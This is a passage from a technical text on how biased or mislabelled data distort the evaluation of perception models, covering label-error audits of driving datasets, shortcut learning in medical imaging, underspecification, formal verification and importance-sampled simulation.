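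Leakage could go unchecked between roles. One system designer did not consider it, seeing it as a matter for implementation. The verification engineers thought mainly about whether the tests covered every scenario, and said they had never come across leakage at work. Several believed their colleagues had caught it earlier. They may have been right, but a verification engineer who receives only a finished score cannot tell. The definition that Babu and colleagues drew from the interviews covers only identical or similar data in the training and test sets, and omits repeated model selection on one test set. The interviews covered ten people at one company, so they cannot show how common these gaps are.

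### Random and shared label errors

A test compares the detector's output with labels drawn by people, who sometimes make mistakes. Some of these mistakes are random. If annotators skip one pedestrian in ten, regardless of how visible that person is, the measured miss rate is still correct on average but is based on fewer cases. Other random mistakes make a detector look worse than it is. If 2% of the objects labeled as pedestrians in a test set are really bollards, a perfect detector will have a measured miss rate of 2%.

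Errors that annotators and the detector share are more dangerous, because they hide failures. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians in the dark, and annotators labelled 900 of them. The detector misses 150 pedestrians, but 80 of those have no label, so the test counts only 70 misses.

| | Labelled | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds | 830 | 20 | 850 |
| Detector misses | 70 | 80 | 150 |
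| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians, and the annotators label only 900 of them. The detector misses 150 of the 1,000, so its true miss rate is 15%. But 80 of the people it misses are also unlabelled, so the testers count only 70 misses among the 900 labelled pedestrians and report a miss rate of 7.8%. They also count the 20 unlabelled people the detector did find as false alarms. If the annotators had skipped people at random, only about 15 of the 150 misses would have lacked a label, and the measured miss rate would have been about 135/900, or 15%.

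In general, if a is the share of missed people who have no label and b is the share of all people who have no label,

measured miss rate = true miss rate × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

Here a is 53% and b is 10%. The measured rate is too low whenever a exceeds b, and a larger test set labelled the same way won't correct this.

There are good reasons to expect *a* to exceed *b*. A person in dark clothes against a dark hedge is hard for anyone to see. If the same annotators also labelled the training images, the network learned from them that such shapes are background. Labels made by another model can cause the same problem. Written instructions can spread errors too. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) identifies 18 types of labelling error in automated driving, based on interviews with 20 experts from six companies and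 four research institutes. Many are systematic. For example, annotators did not know whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, and instructions can't cover situations that nobody has foreseen. One expert complained that teams repeat their mistakes when they get no feedback during annotation. The study doesn't measure how often each type of error occurs.

### Label errors in driving data

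*Pervasive label errors in test sets destabilize machine learning benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) drew attention to wrong labels in test data. In newer audits of driving images, the most common error is a missing label.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had annotators search again for pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. The original annotators had overlooked 683 people if everyone is included, but 42 if the count is limited to people who were at least 40 pixels tall, whom the new annotators clearly recognized, and who were outside the regions that KITTI marks as "don't care" because it leaves objects there unlabelled. The study's headline figure, that at least 18% of labels were missing or inaccurate, combines overlooked people with badly placed boxes.

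*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to all object classes and four datasets, including Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. Experts who reviewed samples estimated that the original labels left out 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure again includes the "don't care" regions, so the dataset's makers left out many of these objects deliberately. Only 961 of the 22,710 missing KITTI labels were for objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and clearly recognizable.

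The corrected labels raised some of the detectors' scores and lowered others. On Cityscapes, all six detectors scored higher, probably because some detections counted as false alarms were real objects. On KITTI, the mAP of YOLOv8-L fell from 0.75 to 0.27, while that of Grounding DINO, a general detector that takes the names of objects as text, rose from 0.29 to 0.39. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the detectors fine-tuned on KITTI had adapted to its original labels. If so, they had learned to ignore what the annotators left unlabelled, and testing against the original labels could not reveal this. Some of the fall may come from different conventions for drawing boxes, since this version of mAP gives higher scores to boxes that fit tightly. Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first on KITTI, although the researchers call the ranking of the detectors largely stable across datasets.

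### Finding wrong labels

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021, uses a model to find labels that may be wrong. The model must not have trained on the images it checks. For each class, an engineer calculates the average probability that the model gives to that class on images labelled with it. If the average for "cyclist" is 0.7 and the model gives 0.85 for "cyclist" to an image labelled "pedestrian", a person reviews that image. This works for images with a single label each. A pedestrian the annotators missed has no label to check, so methods for object detection look for boxes that a detector draws where the annotators drew none.

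Penquitt and colleagues used their corrected labels to test methods for finding label errors on real errors. Most of the methods used bounding boxes predicted by Grounding DINO. ObjectLab scores how much the labels differ from the detections, and MetaDetect trains a second model to predict which detections without a matching label are correct.

| Boxes sent for review | KITTI errors found | Share that were errors | Cityscapes errors found | Share that were errors |
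|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unmatched detection | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Those with the highest confidence | 62% | 57% | 44% | 28% |
| Those chosen by ObjectLab | 34% | 41% | 39% | 24% |
| Those chosen by MetaDetect | 16% | 51% | 34% | 24% |

Sorting by the detector's confidence found label errors better than the specialized methods did. Reviewing everything finds nearly all the errors, but for KITTI that would mean looking at about 1.7 million boxes. Earlier studies had mostly tested these methods on errors that researchers had inserted, which seem to be easier to find. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains its method on inserted errors and reports that it also outperforms earlier methods on real ones.

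All these methods have a weakness that matters for safety. They can only propose people whom some detector has noticed. In the 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues found that the detector YOLOX proposed only 186 of 330 label errors even at its lowest threshold, and that up to 66% went unnoticed when they also counted small figures. In the example above, a review of the tested detector's output would find the 20 unlabelled people it had detected and none of the 80 it had missed. Adding those 20 labels would lower the measured miss rate to 70/920, or 7.6%, which is even further from the true rate. A different detector can help if it misses different people.

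A second sensor offers more independent evidence. Lidar supplies its own light, so a person in dark clothes may show up as a cluster of points where the camera image shows nothing. Engineers can project each cluster into the image and ask an annotator to look again wherever a label is missing. The two sensors must be aligned in time and space. At 50 km/h, a delay of 50 milliseconds shifts an object by 0.7 m, and experts in the study by Saeeda and colleagues listed poor synchronization among the common sources of error.

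The most direct check is to have other people annotate a random sample from scratch. Suppose they re-examine scenes with 200 of the 1,000 pedestrians and find all 200. About 30 will be misses, which gives a miss rate of 15%, plus or minus 5 points if the cases are independent. Even this small sample is enough to show that 7.8% is too low.

The second annotators should not see the first labels or the detector's boxes. When Penquitt and colleagues suggested a class to annotators, agreement with that class rose by 17 points for kitchen objects in everyday photographs, although the suggestion had no such effect on KITTI. Rushed checking is also harmful. In the 2025 study, the method that took the least work was to ask 11 people "is it a pedestrian?" about each box, and it introduced more errors than it removed. The most careful method took almost four minutes of work per box, including drawing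 it, or about 13 hours for 200 boxes. Even careful annotators miss objects, and the experts estimated that the new labels of 2026 still left out 3.8% of the objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% of those in KITTI. If the second team overlooks the same dimly lit people as the first, the sample will seem to confirm a wrong rate, so it makes sense to give that team the lidar data and brightened images.

### Withheld test sets

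Developers never see a withheld test set. A separate team or an outside body keeps the images and labels, runs the finished model on them and reports the result. Developers then cannot train on the test cases, tune settings to them or drop difficult ones. Each reported score still gives developers some information about the test set. A team that submits 20 versions and keeps the best would again get 8.2% instead of 10%. The holder of the set should therefore limit the number of attempts, report only a pass or a fail where possible, and periodically replace the set with new recordings.

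A quarter of KITTI's official test images have an almost identical image in the training set, even though the test labels are not public. An engineer in the carmaker study proposed a fixed evaluation set from completely different locations, with cases spread evenly over the recorded conditions. Using different locations would remove near copies and shared streets, but testers would have to reweight the results because of the even spread.

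A withheld test set also has the data bias of the pool it came from. A random fifth of a fleet's drives has the same shortage of rare cases as the rest, even if it is kept secret. If the contractor who labelled the training images also labels the withheld ones under the same instructions, the 80 people in the dark will be missing from both sets of labels. The holder of the test set therefore needs its own plan for collecting recordings and different people to label them.

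## Shortcuts, and models that a test cannot tell apart

A pedestrian detector can pass a large, correctly labelled, held-out test by responding to some other feature that appears alongside pedestrians in both the training and test data, rather than to the pedestrians themselves.

### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a fleet collects training images in city centres, where 95% of the people in the road are on a marked crossing, but only 5% of the image regions without a person show one. A crossing's stripes are often easier to recognize than a person in dark clothes. A network that responds to stripes makes fewer errors on these images, so training strengthens that response. The stripes become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but does not predict it reliably in operation.

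In the extreme case, a network responds only to stripes. It misses 5% of the people in the training data and 5% in a test set from the same drives, however large. On country roads where only 20% of people cross at a marked crossing, it misses 80%. Real networks usually combine shortcuts with genuine signs of a person, which makes the drop in detection smaller and harder to notice.

Testers could expose the fault by measuring the miss rate for people away from crossings, if they think of this slice and have enough cases in it. If everyone in the data is on a crossing, no slicing or reweighting can reveal whether the network detects people or the crossing's stripes.

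### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The best-known evidence comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The paper measures performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

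| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources seems far better than the others, but its AUC was only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai. The extra performance came from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. As a result, in nearly three-quarters of the comparisons behind the pooled AUC, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reaches a pooled AUC of 0.861 without using the images.

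The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. The token was hardly necessary, because on average 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

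That experiment showed only that the information was available. To test whether a pneumonia model would use it, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
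|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the disease was correlated with the hospital, the better the model did on the internal test. Its results in Indiana did not improve and probably got worse. But Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 0.09.

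### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, many developers took COVID-19 images from one source and images without COVID-19 from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* by combining 408 images from a repository of COVID-19 X-rays, gathered from publications and websites, with 112,120 older images from NIH. Their network had an AUC of 0.992 on new patients from these sources but only 0.76 on patients from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish data scored 0.995 on that data and 0.70 on the first dataset. The drop was as large for simpler networks, and it remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

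The direction of the X-ray beam shows how much a single shortcut can contribute to a model's performance. In the Spanish data, the beam entered from the front in 58% of the COVID-19 images and 5% of the others. Ranking patients by this alone gives an AUC of about 0.77. In the first dataset the pattern is reversed, and the beam entered from the front in 26% of the COVID-19 repository's images and 40% of NIH's. A network that learned this shortcut in one dataset would therefore do worse in the other.

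DeGrave and colleagues used attribution maps (also called saliency maps), which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output, to look for the features their networks relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left/right markers, the image edges or the shoulders. The researchers then swapped the markers between one image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative image, but fell only from 99.995% to 98.7% for the positive image. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect on either image. This is strong evidence that the marker mattered in these two images, but it doesn't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis.

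### Results from 2024 to 2026

Newer studies still find that performance changes between datasets, though the role of shortcuts is less clear. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model's AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two kinds of network on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On the findings that each site shared with NIH, the average AUC of one network, DenseNet-121, fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. But with the alarm thresholds chosen at NIH, it detected one of 121 cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, compared with 42% of cases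 at NIH, even though its AUC for this condition was still above 0.82. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if all scores drop at a new hospital, the AUC can stay high while hardly any patient reaches the threshold. A shortcut can cause such a drop, but so can different equipment or patients.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect collapsed lungs from the internal features of MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and medical reports. Doctors often treat collapsed lungs with a chest drain. An earlier network studied by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The classifiers trained on MedCLIP's features had AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812.

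This small gap does not show that MedCLIP ignores drains. If the study compared patients with drains only against each other, as its group sizes suggest, a drain could not help the model rank them. A harder test would compare collapsed lungs that have no drain against healthy lungs that have one. The drain labels are also unreliable, since three of five images the researchers inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain". Pedersen and colleagues see signs of shortcuts in how the model's confidence rises in its later layers. But it rises for collapsed lungs both with and without drains, so the model may be recognizing the disease in those layers.

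All these results are medical, so they can't show how common shortcuts are in driving. The KITTI detectors that apparently adapted to the original annotators' habits may have learned a shortcut, since those habits predict the label only in KITTI.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Every network trained on the same data is likely to learn a shortcut that raises the test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines a different problem, underspecification. A training setup is underspecified if it can produce many models that have equal test scores but behave differently in operation. The data then don't determine which of these models the developers get.

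Epidemic models show how a test can fail to tell two models apart. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate only this difference, not β and D separately. With β = 0.3 and D = 10 the growth rate is 0.2 per day, and with β = 0.45 and D = 4 it is also 0.2. Both models fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts 12%.

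D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies images, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting parameters. The researchers then tested each copy on ordinary photographs and on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
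|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

On pixelated images, the best and worst of 50 such copies would typically score about 11 points apart. A copy's ordinary score was almost no help in predicting its score on these images. A larger model trained on far more data did better on every stress test, but its accuracy on images with changed contrast still varied about 20 times as much as its ordinary accuracy.

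The effect also appeared in a medical model intended for real use, which detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions of the model differed only in the random seed for their final training stage. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera type did not easily explain the difference.

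### Approving a retrained model

When developers retrain a model to add data or fix a fault, the new version can pass the old test and still be worse on inputs that the test does not cover. If the ResNet-50 results on pixelated images follow a bell curve, a retrained copy would score at least five points lower on those images than its predecessor about 7% of the time. Their ordinary test scores would rarely differ by more than 0.3 points, so developers who relied on that test alone would approve the worse copy.

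Evidence about the old version's behaviour outside the test therefore doesn't carry over automatically. If a car using the old detector has driven safely through two foggy winters, but the ordinary test contains no fog, an equal score on that test doesn't show how well the new version works in fog. Developers need to repeat the stress tests on each version. They can also train several copies with different seeds before the first approval. If the copies' scores on a stress test vary widely, the behaviour it measures depends on the random seed, so engineers need a requirement and a test for it.

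In *Artificial Intelligence in PET*, Sitek, Ahn and colleagues (2021), most of them in the medical imaging industry, call underspecification a very difficult problem because developers can hardly tell which of several models that test equally well will work in practice. They also worry that every retraining will require a new approval if approval depends on the training data. They think testing on diverse real-world data helps but is not enough, so they emphasize monitoring after release. Monitoring can't replace stress tests for failures that engineers already know how to provoke.

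### Testing on an independent source

The most direct way to look for a shortcut is to test the model on data from another source, such as a different hospital or a different carmaker's fleet. A large drop in performance suggests a shortcut, but it can also come from harder cases or different labelling rules, so DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations.

A stable score shows that the model does not depend heavily on features found only at the original source, but the model may still use shortcuts that both sources share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so part of even the external AUC of 0.76 may come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that detects drains instead of collapsed lungs could do well at many hospitals. In an emergency department, it might miss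 the condition in new patients, who don't have a drain yet.

Better labels in the external test set can also hide a drop in performance. The AUC in Hanoi may have risen because five radiologists agreed on each label there, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Testing on a small external set may detect only large drops, as with Indiana's 39 pneumonia images.

### Changing one factor at a time

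Engineers can test a suspected shortcut by editing only that part of the image. For example, they might erase the stripes of a crossing but keep the person on it. If the detector no longer finds the person, it relied on the stripes, unless the edit itself disturbed the network. To check for that, they should also make edits of the same size elsewhere in the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches.

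If erasing a factor from the images doesn't change the network's output, that factor did not matter on its own in those images, but other shortcuts may remain. The network may also have learned to respond to either of two cues that usually occur together, such as stripes and a traffic light. Erasing one at a time would then change little, although the network would fail on a road with neither.

Some shortcuts can't be cut out of an image because they have no outline. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) shows that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can serve as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. Engineers can adjust these over the whole image. For more complex changes, they can use generative models such as *RoentMod* (2025), which modifies chest X-rays to identify shortcuts.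 But a generative model may learn the same associations as the model under test. If it adds a drain whenever it adds a collapsed lung, it changes two factors instead of one.

### What attribution maps can show

Attribution maps helped DeGrave and colleagues choose which features to edit. Manufacturers may also hope that a doctor will notice when a map highlights the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues used 303,768 decisions per network to test whether maps reveal individual errors. For each map, they divided the share of highlighting on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. A map with no preference for the chest scores 1.

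The DenseNet-121 maps had median scores of about 1.6 at every hospital, for both false and correct alarms, so a doctor would see a plausible map in either case. At NIH, a correct alarm had a higher map score than a false one only 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. In Hanoi this figure was 62%, but the network's confidence did better, at 69%. Combining the map score with measures of confidence, using weights fitted at NIH, improved the AUC for error detection by at most 0.011 at any site. For this network, it made error detection worse in Hanoi, because more focused maps were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

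These results concern errors on single patients, so they don't contradict the use of maps to find possible shortcuts across many images. If a map highlights a marker in the corner, engineers have something to investigate. A map that highlights the lungs is much weaker evidence that the model isn't using a shortcut, because a drain lies in the chest too, and a shortcut such as contrast has no location. The maps also often miss the disease. For 57.5% of findings at Stanford, the peak of the DenseNet-121 map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined, compared with 88.8% for points marked by other radiologists.

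### Training models to differ

Developers can also look for unsuspected shortcuts by training several models that use different features. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) train the models together on the same data and penalize pairs of models that respond to the same small changes in an image. A second penalty keeps the models sensitive to changes that occur in natural images. Without it, the models might differ only in how they respond to meaningless noise.

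If several of these models score equally well, the data do not determine which features to use. In one example, three models gave the same answer when asked whether a man in a photograph was wearing glasses, but relied on different parts of the picture. The ordinary test cannot identify the right model, so someone has to add information, such as images from another setting or the knowledge that a person away from a crossing is still a pedestrian.

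Failing to find a second model with an equal score is less informative. The search may have missed one, or the shortcut may predict the label better than any genuine feature. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect something the doctors knew that the rest of the image doesn't show, so a model that ignored it could score lower on the ordinary test despite being the better choice for new patients.

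Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of images, which would alert a tester even without labels. They agreed on the other 49%, but their average accuracy was only 26%, so a typical pair gave the same wrong answer on at least 23% of images.

### Whether more varied data removes shortcuts

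Collecting data from more places, a common proposal for preventing shortcuts, works if the added data break the link between the shortcut and the label. When Zech and colleagues balanced the data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, knowing the hospital no longer helped the model, and it did about as well in Indiana (0.732) as on the internal test (0.739).

Adding a second source without this balance can create a shortcut. A model trained only on NIH images gains nothing from recognizing the hospital, but once developers add images from Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is much higher, recognizing the hospital greatly helps the model predict pneumonia. Yet the pooled model had the highest AUC in Indiana, 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the models trained on single hospitals. The difference could be chance, but the extra data may well have improved the model while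 making its internal score more misleading. Developers should judge the benefit of new data on a source they did not use for training.

Removing one shortcut can also leave others in place. DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data because all the images came from one region, but the network trained on them lost even more accuracy on outside data. The collections still differed in their hospitals and dates. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient from emergency images with no errors on 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the departments used scanners from different makers and that one stored its images with inverted colours. Balancing pneumonia rates between hospitals would not remove the link between department and pneumonia within Mount Sinai.

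The amount of new data also matters. If the city fleet has recorded 10,000 pedestrians, 95% of them on crossings, and adds 500 on country roads without crossings, about 90% of the pedestrians are still on crossings, so the stripes remain a useful shortcut during training. Developers would have to add many more such cases, give them more weight, or use a training method that suppresses the shortcut.

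Developers can first check how well the recorded circumstances of each image, such as the site, scanner and date, predict its label without the image. They would have seen from the hospital rule's AUC of 0.861 that a pooled score of 0.931 was less impressive than it looked. This check takes almost no effort, but it covers only recorded circumstances.

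## What formal proofs and simulations inherit from biased data

Testing a detector on a set of images, however large, does not show what it will do on other images. A formal proof can cover every input in a defined range, and a simulator can produce situations that no vehicle fleet has recorded. Both still depend on collected data, though less obviously than an ordinary test does.

### What a verifier proves

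A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network has a given property for every input in a range. The most common property is local robustness. An engineer picks a case x, such as an image of a pedestrian, and a distance e. The verifier then has to show that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance e of x

where f(x) is the class the network gives to x. For images, e usually limits how far each pixel may change. With e = 2/255, each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, may rise or fall by at most two steps.

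Suppose a network has two inputs, computes h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and answers "pedestrian" if 2h − 0.1 is above zero. If each input can vary by up to e = 0.1 around x = (0.5, 0.2), x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the final score lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The network therefore answers "pedestrian" for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range, which no finite number of tests could establish. With e = 0.2, the score can fall to −0.1, as it does at the counterexample (0.3, 0.4).

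Verifiers pass ranges through the layers of large networks in a similar way. The ranges become too wide because the calculation ignores some of the links between values, so a verifier may fail to prove a true property. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) distinguishes two responses. Complete methods keep splitting the problem until they find a proof or a counterexample, which can take hours. Incomplete methods handle larger networks but raise false alarms.

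### Proofs that start from collected cases

Engineers usually take the cases they formally verify from a test set. If the set has no pedestrians in fog, they get no proof about pedestrians in fog.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how 13 tools attempted the same tasks in a yearly competition. One task uses three networks that learned to recognize traffic signs from German images. For each network, the researchers who proposed the task picked three German test images at random and set five values of e. The most accurate network was right on 96.45% of German images but only 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers kept only the kinds of sign that both collections share. A proof about inputs close to a German image doesn't cover the errors on Chinese images.

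The range around each case can also be tiny. In another task, the tools had to prove that a network still recognizes an object in a room when the camera moves slightly. The best tools proved 93 of 100 such properties and refuted six. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a microsecond, so the next camera frame of a drive would fall far outside the proven range.

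A stable answer may also be wrong. If a network mistakes a person in dark clothes for road, a verifier may be able to prove that it does so for every image within e of x. Engineers can rule this out by requiring the network's answer to match the dataset label, because the property then fails at x itself. But the proof then depends on the label being correct. If the annotators overlooked the same person and marked the region as road, the verifier will certify the miss as correct and robust.

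Correct labels don't fully solve this problem. Suppose a person on an unlit road changes no colour value in the image by more than eight steps compared with the empty road. A proof that the network still labels the empty road "road" after any change of up to e = 8/255 then also proves that the network misses this person.

### Properties that need no dataset

When a network has a few inputs with clear meanings, engineers can set the input ranges from the operating conditions instead of from recorded cases. The ACAS Xu networks for drone collision avoidance have five such inputs. According to Urban and Miné, an early verifier took several hours to check the networks' properties, and more than two days in one case. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and refuting 47.

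Some proofs cover every state a system can be in. In one set of 12 competition tasks, verification tools had to determine whether small control systems with two to six inputs satisfy their safety constraints and, once in a safe state, remain in one. Three tools settled all 12, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

Other global properties include monotonicity (a larger input never gives a smaller output) and a form of fairness in which changing a sensitive input, such as sex, never changes the answer. Urban and Miné report that checking this fairness property over all possible inputs could take days for a network with only 20 hidden neurons. Verifiers also exist for other kinds of model, such as collections of decision trees, for which one method in their review was practical with fewer than 200 trees of fewer than five levels each.

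Nobody can specify "every image of a pedestrian" as a range of pixel values, so researchers sometimes place a generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image, in front of the network they want to check. In one competition task, a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The two best tools proved eight of 21 properties and refuted 12. Each proof covers all the images the generator can produce within the given input ranges, but the generator learned from a dataset, and if that dataset had no snow, the proof probably doesn't cover snow.

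Proofs about control can have the same weakness. Two tools settled all 80 tasks about the stability of a small flying vehicle under a learned controller, 68 of them with proofs. The tasks model the vehicle's motion with another network that learned to approximate it, so the proofs hold for the approximation and may not hold for the vehicle itself.

### How far the tools scale

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks (94%) in the competition's main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Researchers chose which tasks to propose, so this rate is weak evidence of how much of a car's perception engineers could verify today.

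The object-detection task, for example, uses a much smaller version of the detector YOLOv2 and images of 52 by 52 pixels, which contain 8,112 colour values. A two-megapixel camera delivers about six million. The property is also weak, since it requires only that at least one box still identifies the same object. Even so, there has been progress. In the previous edition, this task was outside the main track because fewer than half of the teams had voted for it (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

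Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round their results. The organizers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

### Reporting proofs by slice

Developers often summarize local proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves the answer stable. Ladner and colleagues report it for six networks trained to be easier to verify. One network classified 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0% for e = 2/255. The verifier could not decide another 6.6% within 1,000 seconds each, so about 11% were classified correctly but had a counterexample. For e = 8/255, a network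 of the same design classified only 57.2% correctly, and its certified accuracy was 35.5%. Training for larger provable ranges tends to reduce accuracy, and some slices may lose more than others.

These figures are averages over whole test sets, so they can hide poor results on one slice, just as an average miss rate can. Engineers can instead report results for each slice, as in this invented example.

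| Slice | Cases | Correct and proved stable | Correct, with a counterexample | Correct, undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1,900 | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Night | 100 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Snow | 0 | no result | no result | no result | no result |

The certified accuracy over all 2,000 cases is 67.5%, but this average doesn't show the result at night or the absence of snow from the data. If 30% of operation is at night, weighting the results to match gives 55%. Each proof is certain as long as the verifier is sound, but the share of proved cases is still an estimate from a sample. For the 100 night cases, the margin of error on that share is about eight percentage points.

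Even a table like this does not give a failure rate. A local proof rules out errors in one small region, but engineers also need to know how often inputs fall in that region and what happens elsewhere. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) conclude that existing methods can't achieve provable guarantees and propose aiming for statistical ones.

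### How a simulation produces a failure rate

Engineers often build simulated tests from recorded drives. They take a scenario from a recording, such as a car cutting in, and describe it by parameters such as speed and gap. They then vary these parameters and run the driving software in each version. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines the quantity to estimate as the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it encounters in operation.

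Most randomly drawn scenarios are harmless, so testers use importance sampling to test more efficiently. They run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road, then weight the failures to correct for this. If p(x) is the assumed frequency of scenario x on the road and q(x) is its frequency in the test, each failure has weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights over all failures, divided by the number of runs. Stratified testing uses the same correction, but in a simulator testers can produce as many cases of each kind as they want.

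Suppose each run simulates one kilometre. On average, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 1,000 km, and the car hits one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. That makes one collision per million kilometres. With random draws, testers would need about 100 million runs to see 100 collisions. If they put the scenario in half of 200,000 runs, they can also expect 100 collisions. They give each collision a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/200,000, or one collision per million kilometres, from 500 times fewer runs.

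Now suppose this scenario appears in the logs only once every 10,000 km. The weight falls to 0.0002 and the estimate falls to one collision per 10 million km, a tenth of the true rate. If the requirement allows one collision per 5 million km, the car passes with an estimated rate of half the limit, although its true rate is five times the limit.

In general, if p\*(x) is the true frequency of a scenario and r(x) the chance that the car fails in it,

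average estimate − true failure rate = Σ (p(x) − p\*(x)) r(x)

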